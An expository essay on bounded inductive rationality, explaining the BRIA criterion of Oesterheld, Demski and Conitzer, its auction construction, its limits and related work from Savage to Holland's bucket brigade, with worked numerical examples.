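# Bounded Inductive Rationality: How Agents with Limited Computation Can Learn to Choose, Even When They Are Predicted

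## Why a theory of choice for agents with limited computation is needed

Bounded inductive rationality is a theory of rational choice for agents that cannot work out everything that follows from what they know. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes it as a standard for agents that make repeated decisions and learn from the rewards. Roughly, an agent meets the standard if it keeps testing rules of choice whose predicted rewards are higher than it expects to get, and follows the rules that earn those rewards. The theory addresses two kinds of case that the usual account of rational choice handles badly: problems too hard for the agent to compute, and environments that contain predictions of the agent.

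The usual account of rational choice is Bayesian decision theory. An agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be. When it gets new evidence, it multiplies each probability by how likely that possibility made the evidence, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. For example, someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and sees it land heads, should raise the probability that it is two-headed from 1/2 to 2/3. The agent then chooses the option with the highest expected reward, which is the sum over outcomes of probability times value. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, one gamble loses €10 or wins €20 with equal chances, and a second has the same payoffs but loses with probability 2/3. The first is worth €5 on average and the second €0, so an agent who cares only about money prefers the first.

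### Logical omniscience

This account assumes that the agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience. The assumption follows from how probabilities are defined. A probability distribution spreads a total weight of 1 over possible worlds, and the probability of a statement is the weight of the worlds in which it is true. A theorem is true in all of them, so it gets probability 1 however long its proof. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, whether or not the agent has noticed the implication. An agent that knows the rules of chess must therefore already give probability 0 or 1 to the claim that White can force a win from the starting position.

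Real agents have logical uncertainty, which means they are unsure about statements whose truth logic or computation already settles, because they have not worked out the answer. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties of reasoning about a world from inside it, describes an agent that knows the true physics and exact starting conditions of its universe. This agent knows which universe it is in, but it is still unsure of nearly everything that happens there because it can carry out only a small part of the derivation.

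Omniscience is hard to defend as a harmless idealisation, because even a faster computer would not achieve it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable probability distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. The usual defence of the Bayesian rules also fails for agents with limited computation. On this defence, an agent who breaks the rules is irrational because they will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has calculated further than the agent can construct a Dutch book against any agent with anything left to work out. By this test all such agents are irrational, so it does not distinguish sensible agents from foolish ones.

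Assuming omniscience creates two difficulties for a theory of choice. The first is that some problems are too hard to solve in practice. Oesterheld and colleagues mention the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities), planning in two-player games, and judging whether a cryptographic method is safe when its safety depends on a mathematical claim. In each case, Bayesian theory recommends solving the problem and acting on the answer. An agent that cannot solve the problem gets no further guidance, even if its model of the world is perfect.

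The second difficulty arises when the environment refers to the agent's own choice. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to mapping the final route of a road still under construction when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, so no map can be accurate. An omniscient agent that knows its own program likewise knows what it will choose before it chooses, and someone can offer it an option that gives a high reward only if it was going to refuse. Such offers are contrived, but similar conditions arise in ordinary games, where each player reasons about the others and may gain by defeating their predictions. The difficulty remains for agents that aren't omniscient because, as Demski and Garrabrant warn, they may still find out what they are about to do, so a theory for limited agents has to deal with self-reference as well as hard computations.

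### Savage's question and some early replies

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book gave Bayesian decision theory its best-known axioms, raised the first difficulty himself in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). He observed that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply with the axioms, even if the computation costs more than the prize is worth. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would "entail paradox, as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate". (The journal misprinted this passage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it from Savage's draft.)

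The philosopher Ian Hacking replied the same year with *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He proposed replacing logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. A person can know one statement, and know that it implies another, without having drawn the conclusion. Until they draw it, they can doubt the second statement without breaking any rule, so Savage's bettor may give probability 1/10 to each candidate for the digit.

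I. J. Good, a British statistician, went on to describe probabilities that change through thinking alone, which he called evolving and later dynamic probabilities. In chess, for example, a player who analyses a position learns nothing new about the board or the rules, but their estimate of the chance of winning changes with each line they examine. To keep the old axioms intact, Good also imagined an accomplice who knows the digit and tells you only part of what they know. You can then be coherently unsure about what the accomplice knows. A fair objection in the Encyclopedia is that this changes the subject of the uncertainty from a necessary truth to a guessing game.

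Such replies allow for logical uncertainty, which is progress, but they do not settle which uncertain judgements are good. Under Hacking's rule, a bettor who has not computed the digit may assign a probability of 1/10 or 9/10 to a seven, and both are equally acceptable. The replies also leave Savage's own question of when to stop computing unanswered.

Good took up that question in 1971, when he distinguished ordinary rationality from a "type II" rationality that maximises expected utility after taking the costs of deliberation into account. But finding the best deliberation for a given decision is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the decision itself. The economist Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s, had suggested a less demanding method, in which the agent deliberates until some option reaches a preset level of acceptability and then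 takes it. This describes many people and firms quite well, but it is not a general account of what a limited agent ought to do.

### Bounded optimality

In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed to stop judging single actions or single deliberations and to judge whole programs. Fix a machine M, a set of environments **E** with a probability for each, and a measure of value V. The bounded-optimal program is

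l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all programs l that M can run.

Such a program has to exist. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a machine with finite speed and finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so one of them, or several tied for best, does better than the rest. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2^26 bits and can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. Some of these play legal chess, and at least one has the best expected score under tournament rules. A program that searches every line to the end of the game would run out of time long before it found the right move, so it is not the best one.

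A smaller case from the same paper shows what finding the best program involves. A machine has three procedures for choosing an action. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the actions they recommend are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline falls between 0 and 10 seconds, with every moment equally likely, and the machine then acts on the best recommendation available. The 7-second procedure gives the best recommendation, but it finishes in time with probability only 0.3, so running it alone has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 5-second procedure alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one also gives 0.25, and no other program does better.

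This calculation requires someone to know the running times, the values and the distribution of deadlines before the machine starts. It replaces the agent's question of what to do now with the designer's question of which program to install. Russell and Subramanian explicitly place the utility function outside the agent and treat it as defining the designer's problem. This approach is useful for simple systems. In their model of a mail-sorting machine, the optimal sequence of neural networks beat the best single network by about 7% at the best sorting rate, with no extra hardware. They expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to reach over larger spaces of programs, and they offer a looser, asymptotic version. Under this version, a program qualifies if, on a machine some constant factor faster, its worst-case performance on sufficiently complex environments matches that of any other program.

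The looser version still needs a designer, who is also an agent with limited computing power and may also be predicted. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that designing boundedly optimal agents is hard in general, and that the designer may run into the same paradoxes that bounded optimality was supposed to avoid. *Embedded Agency* describes a related problem. Comparing different agents on the same problem requires first dividing the world into an agent and an environment in which that agent could be replaced by another, and an agent inside the world cannot simply observe where that division lies. Still, bounded optimality has the advantage of setting a standard for an actual machine over a finite period, which the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues does not do.

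### Rounds, options and rewards

"Bounded Inductive Rationality" sets a standard that leaves the problem of choosing to the agent and lets it learn. The agent faces an endless sequence of decision problems, DP₁, DP₂, DP₃, and so on, each of which is a finite set of options. In round t, the agent sees the options in DPₜ, picks one, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The options are descriptions in some language, such as "0.6 for certain" or "1 if this digit is a one, otherwise 0", so the agent can reason about them as well as learn from experience. The problems may differ from round to round and may depend on the agent's earlier choices.

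Only the option that the agent takes has a reward. This departs from the standard model of learning by trial, the multi-armed bandit, which imagines a gambler in front of a row of slot machines. In that model, every machine has a payoff in every round, even if the gambler doesn't play it, and theorists judge the gambler against those unseen payoffs. Oesterheld and colleagues leave the rewards of untaken options undefined, because it is unclear what they would mean when the environment responds to a prediction of the agent. As a result, nobody can call a choice mistaken because another option would have had a higher reward that round, and any test of rationality has to rest on the rewards that the agent received.

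The agent's aim is also myopic, in that only the present round's reward counts. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.6 now but spoils every later round, while another gives 0.5 and does no harm. The theory favours the first. This restriction is severe for many purposes, but it separates the question of what to choose now from that of how to plan ahead, so concern for later rounds cannot explain why such an agent passes up a tempting option.

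### Time bounds and limits

The theory limits computation using a notation from computer science. A running time f(t) is O(g(t)) if there are constants k and t₀ such that f(t) ≤ k·g(t) for every t greater than t₀. For instance, 3t² + 50t is O(t²), since it is at most 4t² once t reaches 50. The notation ignores constant factors and early exceptions. In the theory, t is the round number and g is a function, fixed in advance, that never decreases. A rule is efficiently computable if a program can compute its output for round t in O(g(t)) time. If g grows, later rounds allow more computation. The class of all polynomial-time rules does not fit this definition, because no single polynomial g bounds every polynomial, but Oesterheld and colleagues note that their results extend to such classes.

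A bound like this doesn't make any single question hard. Any one binary digit of π, however far out, is either 0 or 1, so one of two trivial programs prints it immediately, even if nobody knows which. Questions become hard only in an endless sequence, which is too long for any stored table of answers. This helps explain why Oesterheld and colleagues say their theory doesn't tell an agent how best to use ten hours of computing on a given problem, or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). They think no theory of rational choice could do so.

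The theory's guarantees hold "in the limit". If an agent's average reward is at least 1/2 in the limit, then for any margin, however small, there is a round after which the average never falls more than that margin below 1/2. There is no bound on how late that round comes, so an agent could choose badly in each of its first billion rounds and still satisfy the guarantee. The agent may also keep making mistakes forever, provided that they become rare enough. For example, an agent that errs only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later square number errs infinitely often, but by round 1,000,000 it has made 1,000 mistakes, or 0.1% of its choices, and the share keeps falling. If no feasible computation predicts remote digits of π better than chance, a rational agent must come to bet on them at even odds, but it may start out at any odds.

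## The rationality criterion: estimates, promises and tests

An agent that sees only the rewards of the options it takes could follow the simple rule of doing more of whatever has brought high rewards. The psychologist Edward Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, called this the law of effect. When a situation recurs, an animal is more likely to repeat a response that led to satisfaction and less likely to repeat one that led to discomfort. A cat that escapes from a box by turning a button and finds food outside will turn the button sooner the next time.

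The rule of doing what has worked before is attractive because it uses only rewards that the agent has received. Nobody can test a claim about the reward an untaken option would have given. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) studies the rule in problems where the environment predicts the agent.

### Why past rewards are not enough

Thorndike's law applies when the same situation recurs, but the problems in a decision problem sequence rarely repeat exactly. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore restate the law for policies, which are rules that map what the agent observes to an option. In this version, the agent follows a policy more often if following it has brought high rewards, but they show that this version fails.

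In their counterexample, the options are numbers between 0 and 1, and the reward is the number chosen. The best policy is to take the largest number. A worse policy takes the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one, and the largest number otherwise. Suppose that odd rounds offer 0.2 and 0.4, even rounds offer 0.6 and 0.9, and the agent happens to try the best policy only in odd rounds and the worse one only in even rounds. The best policy then averages 0.4 per trial and the worse one 0.6. An agent that compares these averages will adopt the worse policy in every round and average 0.5, although the best policy would average 0.65.

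The agent doesn't know which features of a round are relevant, so it can't repair the rule by making sure it tests both policies on rounds that share them. Testing the policies in turn is fair in many sequences, but it produces this bias when high and low numbers alternate. Every deterministic way of deciding which policy to test gives an unfair comparison on some sequence of problems. Testing at random would remove the bias, as it does in a medical trial, but only if the random draws are independent of the environment, and Oesterheld and colleagues don't want their theory to depend on that.

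Bounded Inductive Rationality solves this by attaching to each policy a promise of how much it will earn in each round. For the best policy, the promise is 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even rounds. Its low earnings in odd rounds no longer count against it, since they match the promise. In even rounds, the promised 0.9 exceeds the 0.6 that the agent gets from the worse policy, and the agent can't justify ignoring the better policy by pointing to a broken promise. The criterion compares each policy's earnings with that policy's own promises, so it no longer matters that the agent tried the two policies in different rounds.

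### The definitions

In this theory, a hypothesis consists of a policy and its promises. In round t, it recommends an option from DPₜ and promises a reward pₜ, between 0 and 1, for taking it. It makes no prediction about the other options, so the agent can check the promise by taking the recommended option. The agent likewise chooses an option cₜ from DPₜ in each round and estimates the reward it will get as eₜ, also between 0 and 1. Oesterheld and colleagues call this an estimating agent.

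The criterion is relative to a set of hypotheses, H. H might contain every computable hypothesis, every neural network with three layers or every program of 8 megabytes. It should include any hypothesis the agent is willing to consider, much as a Bayesian gives some probability to every possibility they take seriously. In most of the theorems, H is the set of efficiently computable hypotheses.

The first requirement is that the agent's estimates should not be systematically higher than its rewards. Its cumulative overestimation after T rounds is

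L(T) = (e₁ − r₁) + (e₂ − r₂) + … + (e_T − r_T).

The agent does not overestimate on average in the limit if, for every ε > 0, there is a round after which L(T)/T never exceeds ε. For example, suppose an agent always gets 2/3, but estimates 1 for its first 100 rounds and 2/3 from then on. Its total overestimation L(T) rises to 33.3 and stays there. The average per round, L(T)/T, is 0.33 at round 100 and 0.0033 at round 10,000, and keeps falling towards 0, so the agent meets this condition. An agent whose estimates are always too low also meets it.

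The second requirement, coverage, limits when the agent may ignore a hypothesis. It needs three further definitions:

- A hypothesis outpromises the agent in round t, and the agent rejects it, if pₜ > eₜ. A tie does not count.
- A test set M for a hypothesis is a set of rounds in all of which the agent takes the option that the hypothesis recommends.
- The record of the hypothesis on M, written R(T), is the sum of rₜ − pₜ over the rounds t in M up to round T.

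Let B be the set of rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis. The agent covers the hypothesis with test set M if either B is finite, or R(T) goes to minus infinity as T runs through the rounds in B. So an agent that rejects a hypothesis infinitely often needs evidence against it that keeps growing. After some round, the agent may reject the hypothesis only when its record is below −100, after some later round only when it is below −1,000, and so on. If the record recovers, perhaps because the hypothesis does better on later problems, the agent must stop rejecting it until the record falls again.

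A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, is an agent that does not overestimate on average in the limit and that covers every hypothesis in H with some test set.

A test set need not include every round in which the agent took the recommended option, so an agent could choose its tests unfairly. Suppose a bet pays 1 or 0 with equal chances, and a hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.4. The hypothesis keeps its promises on average, but an agent that counted only the rounds in which the bet paid 0 could give it a terrible record. Oesterheld and colleagues guard against this by treating the test sets as part of the agent. When they assume that an agent can run within some time bound, they mean that it can also list, within that bound, the hypotheses it is testing in the current round. The agent therefore can't pick out losing rounds unless it can predict them.

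A hypothesis can also abstain by promising 0. Such a promise never exceeds the agent's estimate, and since rewards are never negative, a test in that round cannot lower the record. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent that covers a hypothesis still covers it after dropping all such tests. Hypotheses can therefore specialise, for example by promising more than 0 only in rounds that offer chess problems.

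### Four hypotheses about one choice

The definitions are easier to follow in a case where every round offers the same two options, "1/3" and "2/3", which pay what their names say. Here are four hypotheses about what to do:

| Hypothesis | Recommends | Promises | Change in record per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and good | "2/3" | 2/3 | 0 |
| Honest and poor | "1/3" | 1/3 | 0 |
| Overpromising | "1/3" | 1 | −2/3 |
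| Underpromising | "2/3" | 1/2 | +1/6 |

The honest and good hypothesis has a record of 0 on any test set, so the agent may reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least 2/3. Since the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must also reach 2/3 in the limit. With these options, the agent must take "2/3" in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

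Once the estimate is at least 2/3, the honest and poor hypothesis never outpromises the agent, so the agent never has to test it. This is sensible because the hypothesis promises less than the agent already gets.

The overpromising hypothesis is harder to deal with. The agent cannot match its promise by always estimating 1, because it would then overestimate by at least 1/3 a round. It must therefore reject the hypothesis infinitely often, and to justify this it must test the hypothesis infinitely often. It may space the tests further and further apart. An agent that tests in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on will have made 20 tests by round 1,000,000. The record is then −13.3, and the agent has lost about 6.7 in reward by testing, or less than 0.00001 a round. If it now stopped testing for good, the record would stay at −13.3 while the rejections continued, and coverage would fail. The agent has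 reason to keep testing even though the hypothesis has failed every test, because it has no guarantee that an option that has given low rewards for a million rounds will go on doing so.

The underpromising hypothesis gives the same advice as the honest and good one but helps the agent much less. If H contained nothing else, the agent could take each option half the time, estimate 1/2, earn 1/2 on average and never reject it. The criterion requires the agent only to match what reliable hypotheses promise, which may be less than it would earn by following them. A good policy therefore has its full effect only if H includes a version of it with accurate promises.

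Even in this simple case, the agent can't settle on an estimate of exactly 2/3 if H is the set of efficiently computable hypotheses. One hypothesis in H recommends "2/3" and promises 2/3 + 1/(3t²). This hypothesis would outpromise such an agent in every round, but the excess promises add up to only about 0.55 over infinitely many rounds, so its record would never fall below −0.55. The agent therefore has to estimate slightly more than 2/3, by a margin that shrinks over time. The first requirement allows this because it restricts only average overestimation.

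Neither requirement constrains the agent's choices without the other. An agent that always takes "1/3" and estimates 1/3 never overestimates. An agent that always takes "1/3" and estimates 1 covers every hypothesis in any H, because no promise can exceed 1 and so the agent never rejects a hypothesis. When both requirements apply, hypotheses that keep their promises raise the agent's estimates, and the ban on overestimation requires its rewards to keep up with those estimates. The same reasoning shows that a BRIA learns to take the largest number in the counterexample to the law of effect, and it extends to harder cases such as bets on digits of π.

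### What the criterion does not demand

Both requirements concern only the limit, so the criterion does not set a speed of learning, and an agent can behave foolishly for any finite time and still satisfy it. The agent also does not have to try simple hypotheses before complicated ones. *Logical Induction* (2016), whose theory of belief partly inspired this one, has a similar weakness and describes its own algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

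Oesterheld and colleagues accept this weakness in order to have a standard that agents can meet. Unlike boundedly optimal programs, BRIAs can be constructed by a general method, which holds an auction among the hypotheses.

Some weakening of this kind is unavoidable if H contains all efficiently computable hypotheses, because no agent could match all of them by a fixed deadline. Suppose that in each round one of two options has a payoff of 1 and the other has a payoff of 0. For any deterministic agent and any deadline T, some pattern of payoffs gives the agent 0 in each of the first T rounds. But H contains a hypothesis that stores the right option for each of those rounds and promises 1.

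The philosophy of induction has a similar problem. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, considers someone who observes ravens to find out whether all of them are black. Even if any raven of another colour would eventually turn up, no fixed number of observations guarantees the right answer, because the first such raven may come later. On Lin's view, a learner should meet the highest standard that some method can meet for the problem at hand. This supports giving up on a single deadline, but less clearly supports giving up on deadlines altogether, because a stricter criterion might set a separate deadline for each hypothesis, later for more complicated ones. Lin also wants the long-run standard to constrain what the learner does in the short run, which the BRIA criterion doesn't do.

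The rare mistakes that a limit guarantee allows may also fall in the rounds where the choice matters most. Suppose the square-numbered rounds offer "0" and "1", and all other rounds offer "0.50" and "0.51". A BRIA may take "0" in every square-numbered round while estimating each time that it will get 1. No hypothesis can promise more than this estimate in those rounds, and the rounds are too rare to affect the BRIA's average overestimation in the limit.

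The restriction to the present round's reward also rules out some profitable plans. Suppose rounds come in pairs. In the first round of each pair, "spend" yields 0.4 and "invest" yields 0. The second round has a single option, which yields 1 if the agent has just invested and 0.4 if it hasn't. Always investing earns an average of 0.5 a round, and always spending earns 0.4. But a hypothesis that recommends "spend" and promises 0.4 always keeps its promise, so a BRIA must come to estimate at least 0.4 in the first round of every pair. Each time it invests, it gets at least 0.4 less than its estimate. It cannot make up the difference in the second round, because another hypothesis correctly promises the full 1 there, and the agent's estimate has to match. If it invests in more than a vanishing share of pairs, it overestimates, so the criterion requires it to give up a fifth of what it could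 earn.

Tests can also do permanent damage. Suppose each round offers a lever and the option "0.5", which gives a reward of 0.5. Pulling the lever gives a reward of 0 and leaves only options with reward 0 in every later round. Some hypothesis in H recommends the lever and promises 1. An agent that never pulls the lever must either reject this hypothesis forever without testing it, which violates coverage, or estimate 1 in all but finitely many rounds while receiving 0.5, which is overestimation. So every BRIA eventually pulls the lever. It can still satisfy the criterion afterwards by lowering its estimates to nearly 0.

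Other theories of learning have the same problem when their guarantees require the agent to try everything. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that learn from rewards, care about the future (unlike BRIAs), and are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. Unless the true environment allows near-maximal rewards forever, such an agent almost surely ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer bring about its own destruction. This counts as a loss of capacity because people and autopilots can normally do themselves harm. An agent caught in a trap still meets the guarantee, since it is doing as well as any agent could from there. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), such an agent even has to explore all the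 traps, because they might contain large rewards.

Proposed remedies change the agent's objective and whom it can ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define each round's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and have the agent maximise the product of the payoffs. An average would be misleading, because an agent that survives each round with probability 0.99 has an average payoff of 0.99 but a chance below 1% of surviving 500 rounds. The agent may also ask a mentor a limited number of questions. In general, it must either keep asking forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, without catastrophes, there is an algorithm whose shortfall and rate of asking both go to 0 as the number of rounds grows.

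*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes how to turn an ordinary learning algorithm into one that avoids catastrophe. The agent follows the original algorithm in situations close to ones it has already asked about, and asks a mentor for help in all others. A BRIA could not simply adopt this policy, because it would still have to pull the lever to satisfy coverage. The criterion would need an exception that lets the agent skip testing a hypothesis when the mentor warns against it, and the agent would then depend on someone who already knows which options are dangerous.

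## An auction among hypotheses that meets the criterion

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by constructing one. Their agent holds an auction among the hypotheses in every round and follows the highest bidder's recommendation. Each hypothesis has an account that limits its bids, so one that repeatedly yields less reward than it promised runs out of money and loses later auctions.

The hypotheses form a numbered list, H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on. The money in a hypothesis's account is its wealth, which starts at 0. Round t has four steps:

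1. Each hypothesis recommends an option and makes a promise. Its bid is its promise or its wealth, whichever is smaller.
2. The highest bid wins, and the agent may break ties in any way. The agent takes the winner's option, and the winning bid becomes its estimate eₜ.
3. The winner pays its bid and keeps the reward rₜ, so its wealth changes by rₜ − eₜ. The other hypotheses pay nothing.
4. Each hypothesis Hᵢ, winner or not, receives an allowance A(t, i).

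An allowance schedule needs two properties. Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity over time, and the total paid to all hypotheses, averaged over the rounds so far, must shrink to 0. Many schedules meet both requirements. One example gives hypothesis Hᵢ an allowance in round t of A(t, i) = 1/(t·i²) if i is less than t, and 0 otherwise. In round 10, H₁ receives 1/10, H₂ receives 1/40, H₃ receives 1/90, and H₁₀ and all later hypotheses receive nothing. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The average payout shrinks to 0 because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, which keeps the total paid in round t below 1.65/t.

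The type of auction matters little. Bids are calculated from promises and wealth, so the agent doesn't need rules that encourage honest bidding. Oesterheld and colleagues chose this format for its simplicity and note that the winner could instead pay the second-highest bid.

### Five rounds by hand

Suppose every round offers a choice between a sure 0.6 and a bet that pays the value of a random binary digit, 0 or 1. H₁ takes the sure 0.6 and promises 0.6. H₂ takes the bet and promises 0.9, although the bet is worth only 0.5 on average. To keep the example short, both hypotheses receive allowances from round 1, with H₁ getting 1/t and H₂ getting 1/(4t) in round t. H₂ wins the opening tie, and the digit is 1 in round 1 and 0 in rounds 2 and 5.

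| Round | Wealth of H₁ | Bid of H₁ | Wealth of H₂ | Bid of H₂ | Winner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | H₂ | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.9 | H₂ | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.475 | 0.475 | H₁ | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.833 | 0.6 | 0.558 | 0.558 | H₁ | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.083 | 0.6 | 0.621 | 0.621 | H₂ | 0 |

In round 1 both accounts are empty, so H₂ wins with a bid of 0. It keeps the reward of 1 and receives an allowance of 0.25. In round 2 it can bid its full promise of 0.9, and it loses it all. In rounds 3 and 4 it has less than 0.6, so H₁ wins. H₁ gets back what it pays, so its wealth changes only through its allowance. By round 5, H₂ has 0.621, just enough to win, but the digit is 0 again, so it loses its bid and is left with that round's allowance of 0.05.

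H₂'s wealth must now build up again. It next passes 0.6 after round 50, so H₂ wins round 51. If that round's digit is also 0, H₂ next wins at about round 560.

If a tested digit is 1, H₂ wins enough to fund further tests, but not many. From round 2 on, H₂ pays between 0.6 and 0.9 for a bet worth 0.5, so it loses between 0.1 and 0.4 per test on average. Only its allowances can cover these losses, and by round t the allowances add up to roughly a quarter of the natural logarithm of t. The number of tests is therefore of order log t. Between round 6 and round 1,000,000, for example, H₂ receives about 3.03 in allowances, which together with the 0.05 it already had pays for at most 31 tests on average. The tests never stop altogether, because if they did, H₂'s wealth would grow until it could outbid H₁ again.

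### Why the auction produces a BRIA

The first requirement is that the agent does not overestimate on average in the limit. Money enters the accounts only as allowances and rewards, and it leaves only as winning bids, which are the agent's estimates. After T rounds, therefore,

total wealth = total allowance − L(T),

where L(T) is the agent's cumulative overestimation. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, and rewards are never negative, so total wealth is never negative either. L(T) is therefore at most the total allowance. With the example schedule, this is at most about 12.3 over the first 1,000 rounds, or 0.0123 a round. Over 1,000,000 rounds it is at most 23.7, or 0.000024 a round. In the five rounds above, the agent overestimates by 0.52 in total, and the two hypotheses receive 2.85 in allowances.

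For coverage, let the test set of Hᵢ be the rounds it wins. If Hᵢ outpromises the agent in some round, then Hᵢ must have bid less than it promised, because the agent's estimate is the highest bid. This happens only if the wealth of Hᵢ is less than its promise, and hence less than 1. A hypothesis that the agent rejects must therefore have spent nearly all of its allowances.

The next step of the proof connects wealth to the record, and here the paper contains a slip. It sets a hypothesis's wealth equal to its total allowance plus its record, as if every winner paid its full promise. In fact, a winner pays less than that when its wealth caps its bid. H₂ promised 0.9 in each of its three tests but paid 0, 0.9 and 0.621. Its record after round 5 is 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −1.7, and its allowances come to 0.57. These add up to −1.13, but its actual wealth is 0.05. The correct relation is an inequality:

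wealth ≥ total allowance + record.

The proof still holds because it needs only this direction. Whenever the agent rejects Hᵢ, the record of Hᵢ before that round must be below 1 minus its total allowance, and a single round can add at most 1 to the record. The total allowance grows without limit, so if the agent rejects Hᵢ infinitely often, the record goes to minus infinity over the rounds of rejection, as coverage requires.

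This argument holds no matter where the problems and rewards come from. They may be random, or an adversary who knows the agent's program may choose them.

### The cost of running the auction

The allowance schedule lets each auction finish even though there are infinitely many bidders. Before its first allowance, a hypothesis has no wealth and can only bid 0, so the agent can ignore it until then. Under the example schedule, the agent has to consider only t − 1 hypotheses in round t.

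Suppose that each hypothesis runs in O(g(t)) time. A round then takes at most q(t)g(t) time, where q(t) is the number of active hypotheses times the largest of their constant factors. The factor q(t) must grow to infinity, because every hypothesis must eventually become active and the constants in the class have no upper limit. But the agent can admit new hypotheses arbitrarily slowly. Even if H₁₀ is not admitted until round 10 billion, its allowances from then on still add up to infinity.

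The auction construction gives Theorem 1 of Oesterheld and colleagues. If a program can list the hypotheses in H, each of them runs in O(g(t)) time, and g grows at least as fast as log t, then some BRIA that covers H runs in O(g(t)q(t)) time. The factor q can grow arbitrarily slowly, as long as it is efficiently computable.

Theorem 2 shows that the agent needs some such factor. Suppose a BRIA covered every O(g(t)) hypothesis and ran in O(g(t)) time. Then H would contain a hypothesis that runs a copy of the agent. Whenever the round offers at least two options and the agent's estimate is below 1, this hypothesis recommends an option that the agent does not take, and promises 1. In all other rounds it promises 0.

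If the hypothesis promises 1 in infinitely many rounds, the agent rejects it infinitely often. The agent never tests the hypothesis in those rounds, because it always takes a different option. Tests in the other rounds, where the hypothesis promises 0, cannot lower the hypothesis's record. So the agent does not cover the hypothesis and is not a BRIA. By the same argument, no computable agent can cover all computable hypotheses if such rounds keep occurring. The auction avoids this problem because it takes longer to run than any hypothesis in H, so none of them can simulate it in time.

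### Waiting times and practical use

One question that Oesterheld and colleagues leave open is whether the theory can help anyone build better systems. Each round, the agent takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses it uses, which looks encouraging, but it can need an enormous number of rounds.

Suppose the agent already estimates 0.6 in every round and a better hypothesis is further down the list. Under the example schedule, that hypothesis has to accumulate more than 0.6 before it can win for the first time. This takes H₃ about 780 rounds, H₅ about 18 million, and H₁₀ about 10²⁷. If H₁₀ could deliver a reward of 1 every time, the agent would give up 0.4 per round until H₁₀ first won.

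With larger allowances of 1/(√t·i²), which also satisfy both conditions, H₁₀ can win much sooner, at about round 1,100. But the bound on overestimation is weaker, at about 0.10 a round over the first 1,000 rounds, compared with 0.012 before. Putting plausible rules near the top of the list is much like giving them a higher prior probability in Bayesian reasoning, and wealth then plays a role similar to a posterior's.

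A realistic application would probably use a short list of rules. With 20 rules, the agent can admit all of them in round 1 and give each an allowance of 1/t in round t. The auction then takes little more computation than running the 20 rules, and overestimation averages at most about 0.02 a round over the first 10,000 rounds. Theorem 2 is no obstacle, because the list need not contain a rule that copies the agent. However, the guarantee covers only those 20 rules, so the agent may never discover a better rule outside the list.

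### Holland's bucket brigade

The idea of auctioning the right to act among rules is much older than BRIA theory and arose from a different problem. In *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, Holland (1985) wanted a program to reward the early steps that make a later success possible. His programs, called classifier systems, consist of many rules of the form "if this condition holds, send this message". Each rule has a strength, which corresponds to wealth. Rules whose conditions hold make bids, and the highest bidders become active.

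The winner pays its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it. If its own message triggers another rule in the next step, it receives that rule's bid. Any reward from the environment goes to the rules that are active at the time. Rewards thus pass back along the chain of rules that led to them. A rule loses money if it triggers others without creating the conditions they need, because those rules then often fail to act and pay it nothing.

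Holland's rules make no separate promises. Each rule bids a fixed fraction of its strength, with a larger fraction for rules with more specific conditions, and its bids come to reflect its average income. For example, if a rule bids an eighth of its strength and takes in 1 every time it acts, its strength settles at 8 and its bid at 1. In the counterexample to the law of effect, the policy of taking the largest number would need to bid 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even ones. A single rule can't do that, so Holland's system would need a separate rule for each kind of round.

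Credit also travels slowly, so a rule that acts n steps before the reward gains nothing from it until the whole sequence has been repeated about n times. Holland proposed speeding this up with general rules that stay active throughout a plan, such as going home. He also expected the bidding to produce "default hierarchies", in which a general rule handles most cases and more specific rules outbid it where it tends to be wrong.

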